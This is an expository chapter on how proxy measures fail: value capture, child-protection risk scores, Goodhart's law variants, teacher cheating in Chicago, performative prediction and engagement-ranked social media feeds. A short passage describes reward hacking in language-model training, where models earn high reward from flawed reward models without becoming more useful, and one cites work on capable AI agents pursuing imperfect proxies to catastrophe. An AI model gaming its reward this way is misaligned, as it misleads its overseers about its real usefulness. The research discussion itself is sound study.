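A score can also change what people value, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and gradually comes to reason with that version instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about the daily total even when their knees hurt. Unlike Goodhart's law, which describes what happens to a measure under pressure, value capture is about changes in the people who use it.

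A caseworker captured by the score would come to see the job as finding children with high scores, rather than using the score as a clue while still trying to protect children. Capture also differs from following a recommendation for fear of blame, as Kentucky's judges may have done. Someone who fears blame can still value other things, and may stop following the recommendation when it no longer protects them from blame.

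Green and Chen's results come closest to supporting Nguyen's claim, since participants gave risk more weight after seeing a number. But weighing risk more heavily during an online experiment is a much weaker effect than adopting the number as one's own aim. Participants may have returned to their old priorities as soon as the experiment ended.

If capture were common in child protection, workers should increasingly investigate the children with the highest scores, and should keep doing so when no score is available. The Larimer trial is a partial test, because the same staff handled families with and without scores. They did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children in either group. In interviews, they said they had not changed their approach to families without scores. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the tool as a summary of a family's history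 that did not cover every kind of future danger.

Experience seems to have weakened the influence of scores in another county. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation kept staff from seeing scores in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. Vaithianathan has helped develop such tools. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive response more often. Access had no effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects it did have faded over time, whereas capture should have made them grow.

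Another test came by accident in Allegheny County, where a fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores during its first year. Staff made decisions that matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the incorrect ones they were shown, so they must have been relying on other information about the families. Even so, some of the county's staff have told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Either could change their decisions without changing their values.

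None of these studies directly measured what workers valued, and the Larimer trial lasted only 17 months. Step counts and grades may also be more likely than risk scores to change what people value, because they measure a person's own success. A risk score describes a family, so a caseworker gains nothing personally from a high or low score. That could change if managers began to assess caseworkers by how often they agreed with the score.

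Agencies may be more prone than individual caseworkers to treating the score as the standard for a good decision. The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which developed Douglas County's tool, calculated scores for reports made before the county adopted it and found that staff had dismissed many of the highest-risk reports and investigated many of the lowest-risk ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services similarly describes its own earlier decisions as a problem that its tool would help correct. Such mismatches are a reasonable warning sign, since Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores have more hospital visits for likely maltreatment. But an agency is mistaken if it defines a good decision as one that agrees with the score. By that measure, the Larimer trial achieved nothing, because workers were no more likely than before to investigate high-scoring children,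 even though fewer children seem to have been hurt.

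## What selection and gaming do to a measure

If an agency rated its caseworkers by how often they agreed with a risk score, agreement would probably rise. Managers would not know whether the caseworkers had come to trust the score or had just stopped challenging it, and they would learn little about whether children were safer. People usually call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, but the name covers several processes, some much more damaging than others.

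### Two laws from the 1970s

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about central banks that had begun in the early 1970s to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, in order to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure that amount, each country tended to choose the one that had followed national income most steadily. Hacche writes in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* that one Bank of England study had found such relationships accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash explained some of this, but the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

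Goodhart (1975) turned this observation into a law in *Problems of monetary management*, at a conference in Sydney. The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In an account reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited evidence. The account gives two reasons why it often holds. People change their behaviour to meet a target once they have an incentive to, and the authorities, who also want to report success, may ignore signs that somebody is manipulating the figures.

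The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A target here is a figure that people try to hit, whether or not it is also an outcome that a model predicts.

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell added that the indicator will also distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One example was American police departments that were judged by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to old burglaries, probably including some they had not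 committed. The police figures improved, but the false confessions made them less informative and the justice system worse.

### Selecting on an honest but noisy score

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart happens whenever an institution selects people using a measure that contains some error, even if nobody is dishonest or changes their behaviour.

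Suppose a university wants students with high academic ability, G, and selects them with a test score, M. The score equals ability plus an error that has nothing to do with ability, such as luck with the questions:

M = G + error

Measure everything from the average applicant, so that G, M and the error all average zero, and assume that G and the error follow bell curves. The best estimate of G from M is then M multiplied by the covariance of G and M, divided by the variance of M. Because the error is unrelated to G, that covariance is just the variance of G, and the variance of M is the sum of the two variances. This gives

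E[G | M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If ability and error both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. Applicants who score 4 have an average ability of 2, because they tend to be both able and lucky, and that luck won't help them at university.

Suppose the university has a second goal, H, such as willingness to help other students, which has a correlation of −0.3 with the test score. The table shows what happens as the university becomes more selective, with H in standard deviations.

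| Applicants admitted | Average M | Average G | Average G if the university could select on G | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | −0.53 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | −0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | −1.01 |

The top 1 percent of a bell curve is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The test score M has a standard deviation of 1.41, the square root of 2, so admitted students average 3.77 on the test and half that, about 1.89, in ability. The university gets about 71 percent of the ability it would have gotten with a perfect test, which is far better than admitting people at random.

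The loss on H is easier to miss because the test scores don't show it. A weak negative correlation in the whole pool leaves the admitted students 0.80 standard deviations below average on H. If the university values a standard deviation of H more than about 2.4 times as much as one of G, it would do better to admit students at random.

Regressional Goodhart may not deserve its name, because M is still as good a guide to any one applicant as it was before. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, advises people who face only this problem to keep choosing whoever scores highest, but to expect less than the scores suggest. A second measure with an unrelated error can show how much less.

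However, the measure can look as though it has collapsed. In the whole pool, M and G have a correlation of 0.71. Among the top 1 percent it is only about 0.30, because everyone admitted has a similar score and most of the remaining differences in ability have nothing to do with the test. A university that checked its test on its own students might wrongly conclude that the test was almost useless. (LSAC's correction for law schools deals with the same effect.)

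Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They prove that when the goal and the error follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among the people selected shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while their average on the goal keeps rising. This remains true even if the error is related to the goal. If their covariance is *c*, the fraction in the formula becomes

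(var(G) + *c*) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2*c*)

The fraction is positive whenever M and G are positively correlated in the whole pool. So if M and G follow bell curves, an institution that has found a positive correlation can be as selective as it likes without making its one goal worse, though it may still harm other goals.

### When the highest scores mean something else

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses basketball as an example. Height helps players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout who judged him by how much height helps ordinary players would have badly overestimated his ability.

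Medical bills could mislead a hospital in the same way. A patient with bills of $20,000 is probably sicker than one with bills of $2,000. But a patient with bills of $2 million may have a rare condition that one expensive drug keeps under control, and may need less help from a nurse than the patient with bills of $20,000. If most patients have modest bills, the few with very large bills will hardly affect the overall correlation between cost and need, but they will be at the top of the list when the hospital fills its care programme.

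Large errors can have a similar effect even if the relationship never changes. Huge errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve, but much more common when they follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, as wealth and city sizes do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether strict selection helps depends on which kind of distribution the errors follow. An extremely high score requires either an exceptional person or an exceptionally large error, and the heavier the tail of the error distribution, the more likely it is that error explains the score.

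The paper considers several cases in which the error is unrelated to the goal. If the goal has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail than a bell curve, stricter selection improves the goal up to a point and then has no further effect. The paper calls this weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so selecting even higher scorers makes the goal worse. The paper calls this strong Goodhart.

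For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of people than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between M and G in the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half of applicants. At 0.99 it is 14 percent, and an institution that wanted only the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any measure of a person is that good. But the rule is much too strict for ordinary tests. At a correlation of 0.5 it would forbid any selection at all, even though a test with bell-shaped errors and a correlation of 0.5 is plainly useful. Luck on a multiple-choice exam can add only so many marks, whereas there is almost no limit to how large a medical bill can be.

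Heavy-tailed errors can do even more harm when they are related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which people with less of the desired quality tended to have larger errors in their favour. As selection became stricter, the average on the goal among those selected fell towards its lowest possible value. It fell faster when the error's tail was somewhat lighter, though still heavy. Admissions would fit this pattern if the weakest writers were the most likely to pay someone to write their essays.

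Similar mathematics applies to training AI models. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward from a reward model, which imitates people's ratings, and penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can make the best-scoring model arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future ones might not.

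### Raising the measure without raising the goal

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone tries to increase a measure, rather than just select people by it, and the measure was only correlated with the goal. Nevada's GRAD score, for example, depends partly on how often pupils and parents log in to check grades. Pupils who log in often may be more likely to graduate because they are organized. If a school made everyone log in each morning, its pupils' scores might rise while their chances of graduating stayed the same. The school could then lose money, because fewer pupils would fall below the cut-off for extra funding.

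The logins cause no such problem as long as the state only observes them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Two tests may then agree less closely than before, because both scores partly reflected how good each pupil was at taking tests. The pupils may be no worse off, but each test would now predict their performance on the other less well.

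More often, people raise a measure by shifting effort toward what it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled this with a worker who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. They had in mind the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

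In the model, the employer pays

wage = fixed amount + *α* × measured result

and the worker weighs this against the cost of effort, which depends only on total effort and not on how the worker divides it. If *α* is above zero, an hour on the measured task earns something and an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing, so the worker puts all their effort into the measured one. If *α* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. They then prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage. That is true even if the measure is reliable and the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

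The result is less extreme when the worker would still do some of both tasks. The case for a bonus then depends on

value of the extra measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to a school but takes half an hour from class discussion, which is worth 30 an hour. The net value of the extra drilling is 10 − 15 = −5, so the school shouldn't reward drilling at all. But the two kinds of teaching may support each other. If fluent readers are easier to teach in a discussion, a bonus for reading results will also encourage discussion, which strengthens the case for paying it. The two sides of the argument about teachers' pay therefore disagree mainly about whether the tasks compete, which the theory doesn't settle but researchers can investigate.

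Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider dividing the work differently, with one person doing the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another doing the rest for a fixed salary. That would be awkward in a primary school, but a university could do something like it. Academic advisers rewarded for raising graduation rates might steer students away from difficult courses, so the university could leave course advice to staff whose pay did not depend on graduation.

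### Cheating in Chicago's classrooms

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people who know the measure and have their own aims. In an often-told story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Schools offer better evidence because researchers can compare them before and after test scores began to matter.

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used standardized tests mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. The district then began placing a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. Pupils in some grades also had to reach minimum scores to move up. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers. They had pupils' answers to every test question in grades three to seven from 1993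 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes with two signs of cheating. One was a large jump in scores followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, since gains from cheating don't carry over to later tests. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half a weak class giving identical correct answers to a run of hard questions. In most classes, the two signs were largely unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, large jumps in scores were much more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the ordinary relationship to these classes to estimate how many would have shown both signs by coincidence, and attributed the excess to cheating.

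By this method, serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses some cheating. When the researchers tested it by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the changes less than 60 percent of the time.

Suspected cheating rose in the classes where the new rules mattered most. In classes one standard deviation below average, each of the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by at least 0.4 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. The rate did not change significantly in stronger classes, which were at little risk under the rules. Nobody's pay depended on the results, and no elementary school on probation had its staff replaced during the period.

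*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes an experiment in which the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002, a few weeks after the usual exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The researchers chose the classes based on students' answers on the usual exam. The table shows the gain since spring 2001, in points on the test's standard scale.

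| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers but ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

On the first maths test, the classes most likely to have cheated had almost the same gain as those with apparently excellent teachers, so prizes for the largest gains would have gone to both. In the classes with ordinary gains, cheating seems to have concealed teaching that was well below average. An inspector who investigated only unusually large gains would have missed those classes.

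Cheating can't have created most of Chicago's gains. If 5 percent of classes inflated their reading gains by 16 points, the average gain would rise by only 0.8 points, out of 14.3. A randomly chosen group of classes also kept 12.2 points of its 14.5-point gain on the retest. But the retest used another version of the same exam, so it could not show whether pupils had learned broadly or only become better at that exam. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that holding schools accountable for scores raised achievement, and some finding that teachers shifted time away from untested subjects. Jacob's earlier study of accountability is among those cited for each finding. Other researchers found that schools placed more children in special education, suspended disruptive pupils during testing periods and served more calories on test days.

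Cheating that has little effect on an average can have a large effect on who comes top. In the admissions example, suppose that one applicant in 100 cheats and gains 4 points on M, and that cheats are on average as able as the other applicants. The correlation between M and G in the whole pool falls from 0.71 to 0.68, which few people would notice. But if the university admits the top 1 percent, cheats take 58 percent of the places, and the average ability of admitted students falls from 1.88 to 1.15. If it admitted the top half instead, only about 2 percent of its students would be cheats.

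### Applicants who respond to the rule

Most people who adapt to a scoring rule do nothing dishonest. They pay for coaching, retake a test, or choose courses that the rule favours. An applicant has reason to do this if

cost per point × points needed to reach the cut-off ≤ value of a place

Suppose the cut-off for a university place is 70 and a place is worth $10,000 to every applicant. Coaching costs one applicant $1,000 a point and another, who lives far from any tutor, $2,000 a point. The first will pay for up to 10 points and the second for up to 5. If coaching lets too many people reach 70, the university may raise the cut-off to 80. An applicant who would have scored 71 without coaching can then get in by paying $1,000 a point, but a better student who would have scored 74 won't pay for the six points she needs if they cost $2,000 each.

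This assumes that coaching teaches nothing except how to score well. If applicants gain their extra points by learning more mathematics, the goal improves along with the measure, and the university may welcome their response to its rule. But the university can't tell from the scores which of the two has happened.

A model trained on past records can't account for how people will respond to its use. It gives weight to an input that predicted the outcome when people had less reason to change that input. Once applicants learn that a summer course raises their score, more of them will take it, and it will be a weaker sign of enthusiasm. The developer can retrain the model, which will give the course less weight, but applicants can respond to the new weights too.

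*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that keeping a measure secret may help against people of ordinary ability, but says nobody really knows how to prevent adversarial Goodhart. In public decisions, secrecy also means that defendants can't challenge the rules applied to them and principals can't help their pupils improve their scores. A developer could instead rely on facts that people can't change, such as age or past convictions. Those are hard to game, but a score built from them gives people no credit for changing their lives.

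### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can alter the outcome even if the person it describes never hears of it. Lenders charge higher interest to borrowers they consider risky, and higher interest makes a loan harder to repay. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10 percent of the time at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to their real risk:

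actual risk = 10% + 0.5 × predicted risk

If the lender predicts that 10 percent of borrowers will default, 15 percent do. When it retrains its model and predicts 15 percent, 17.5 percent default. The forecasts eventually settle at 20 percent, which matches the actual default rate. An auditor would find no error, although half of the risk comes from the higher interest rates that the forecasts led the lender to charge.

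Forecasts that lead to help have the opposite problem. Suppose a school's pupils have a 40 percent chance of dropping out without extra help, and each point of predicted risk brings enough help to lower the real risk by half a point. If the model predicts 40 percent, only 20 percent drop out, so the forecast looks wrong because the school acted on it. If the school then retrains the model on that year's results, the model will predict 20 percent, the school will offer less help, and 30 percent of pupils will drop out. With retraining every year, the dropout rate will swing up and down before settling at about 27 percent.

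In both examples, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the forecast did any good. The same is true of a tool that predicts foster care placement if high scores make placement more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of records is inadequate because the records can't show how people and institutions will react once the algorithm is in use. They illustrate this with a simple simulation in which an algorithm's recommendations change what a user likes.

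### When a measure survives pressure

Selection and gaming do not ruin every measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that a correlation in old data is limited evidence and that a proxy needs testing under the pressures it will face. It adds that stronger optimization does not always make things worse.

A flawed measure does less harm when it is pursued in moderation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable AI agent pursuing an imperfect version of what people want will cause a catastrophe unless its instructions contain an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information allows for some proxy that leads to better results than today's. The admissions example shows a similar pattern, although a university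 is not a superhuman optimizer. Cheating ruined the selection when the university admitted only the top 1 percent of applicants, but hardly mattered when it admitted half.

It also matters who can change the measure and what they would gain by it. A patient has little reason to fake a kidney test and would find it difficult, while an applicant has a strong reason to improve an essay and now has software that can do it in seconds. In Chicago, teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less common in classrooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to keep track of two sets of answers. Jacob and Levitt think that ordinary exam security, like the SAT's, could prevent most of this cheating at relatively low cost. It would not stop schools from suspending their weakest pupils in exam week.

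A measure's past record is most reassuring if it comes from a time when the stakes were already high. Even if a study before 1996 had found that Chicago's test scores were an excellent guide to what pupils knew, it could not have shown how teachers would behave once a bad result could put their school on probation.

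## Engagement as a stand-in for users' well-being

Chicago's schools gave pupils a standardized test once a year, while a social media company scores posts whenever somebody opens its app, and the scores determine what that person sees next. Each decision matters little and nobody reviews it. But the company makes an enormous number of them every day using one formula, so a small fault in what the formula rewards can affect what millions of people read.

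Most of these formulas reward *engagement*, meaning recorded user actions such as clicking, replying and watching. A company can measure engagement within seconds, but it rarely finds out whether seeing a post left someone better off.

### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its main feed in August 2026, including the weights it gives to different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes how it works. The software gathers a few thousand posts and shows the user about 35. For each post, a machine learning model makes about sixty predictions, such as the probability that this user will like it, reply to it or report it, and how long they will look at it. The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds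 up the results:

score = (weight of a like × P(like)) + (weight of a reply × P(reply)) + …

The table applies four of the published weights to invented predictions for two posts.

| Prediction | Weight | Holiday photo | Points | Political insult | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.08 |
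| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | | 0.223 |

The insult ranks higher because the model predicts that the user will argue with it. If the chance of a report were 0.1 percent, the photo would rank higher. Reports have such a large weight partly because they are rare, and their tiny probability would otherwise have almost no effect on the score.

People choose how to weight the probabilities that a machine-learning model predicts. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The company later halved the weight on replies to 13.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights published in August 2026 cut it again, to 5. Each cut made argumentative posts less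 likely to reach the top, even if the model's predictions stayed the same.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to build a feed around well-being. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that connecting with people they care about can improve people's well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

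Facebook put this into practice by assigning points to interactions. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the system from internal documents. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely connected the people were.

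Ten long comments were therefore worth 300 points before any adjustment, whether the commenters were comforting a bereaved friend or insulting each other. The company's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational and angry to suit the new system. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent.

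Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, because comments and reshares had been falling. Hagey and Horwitz reported that when staff proposed ways to limit the spread of false and divisive posts, Zuckerberg was reluctant to adopt them widely if they would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions. By then the phrase meant the point total. Facebook had introduced that total to represent users' well-being, but keeping it high had become a reason to reject changes that might have improved their well-being. Facebook replied that political division in many countries had other causes and had begun long before the change.

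### Why more use can mean less value

People may stay longer on a site without liking what they see, even though nobody forces them to keep scrolling. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a company that treats longer visits as proof of enjoyment can be wrong, even if it only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

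Their model gives each user a reflective self, whose preferences count as what the user really wants, and an impulsive self. The user looks at items one at a time. At first, an item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if the user spent it on something else. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without stopping to think. For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

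items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted to see, and the second part covers the extra items. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
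| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The company can count items but can't see the net value, so it can't distinguish the second feed from the third. In the last row, a visit would average 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so this user quits. If the company can only make the original feed harder to stop viewing, visits are longest when *p* is about 0.83, at which point users view 15 items and gain nothing.

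Tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The net value of a visit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and visits lengthen from 10 items to 11. Beyond that point visits keep getting longer while their value falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until *p* reaches 0.5, and visit length alone doesn't show whether a feed has passed that point.

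Some evidence suggests that this kind of inner conflict is common. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a smartphone experiment in which people were offered a way to limit their own future screen time, and many used it. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. Someone could still object that the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the right ones by definition, when a person who meant to read the news but watched an hour of comedy may have needed the comedy more.

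### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can look for a gap between what people do and what they want by asking them about particular posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; published in a journal in 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

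The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
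| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed at giving people tweets they wanted, so engagement was of some use as a measure of preference. It failed mainly on politics, where the algorithm picked angrier tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but for political tweets at least, that extra time was poor evidence that people valued what they saw.

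Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. From each person's 20 or so tweets, they took the ten that the person rated highest when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like that. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The simulated feed also removed attacks on the reader's own side while leaving about as many attacks on the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading Twitter's choices.

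People who ask for what they want may therefore get a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided. The result might be different with more tweets to choose from, since Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of this small pool. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed was much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side.

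### Experiments with other rankings

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. Three experiments that appeared in 2026 changed people's feeds for weeks or months.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching the algorithm off.

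William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders do this, and assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with a chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party. A third feed limited the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly between the engagement feed and the others, so a company that looked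 only at behaviour might have missed the difference in enjoyment.

The longest of the three studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had a less encouraging result. It used a browser extension to rearrange what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings, including one that promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults, and another that added news from credible outlets.

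| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other, on a 100-point scale | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No detectable effect |

The increase on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't the best way to keep people on the site, so some improvements may cost a company nothing. But the new rankings made users' experiences slightly worse on average. This effect was clearest for the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. A feed that is better for relations between political parties may be less pleasant to read, and neither quality is the same as well-being. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while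 most people use social media on their phones, so a change to the whole platform could have larger effects.

### Average effects on well-being

In experiments, people who give up social media usually feel only a little better, which suggests that engagement is not a very bad target. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day and improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, in which the improvements were 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

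Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being in surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. A correlation that small could hide harm if, for example, lonely teenagers find friends online. But together with the experiments, it is good evidence that social media doesn't make the typical user miserable.

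A small average effect can conceal large effects on some people. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels slightly better, or that one person in ten feels 0.6 standard deviations better and the rest feel no different. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had evidence that some users are harmed. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes company research in which 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Teenagers also told the researchers that they wished they could spend less time on the app but couldn't stop, which fits the idea of a user with two selves. These are the teenagers' own explanations of their feelings, and they could be wrong about the causes. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2021 that research suggested the effects on teenagers were "quite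 small".

Experiments in which people give up an app can't show how they would feel if the company ranked posts differently. Someone might get a lot from keeping in touch with friends and lose nearly as much to late-night scrolling. Giving up the app would barely change that person's well-being, but a better feed could improve it a great deal.

### Court cases over addictive design

Courts have had to consider harm to individuals rather than averages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. The jury awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent.

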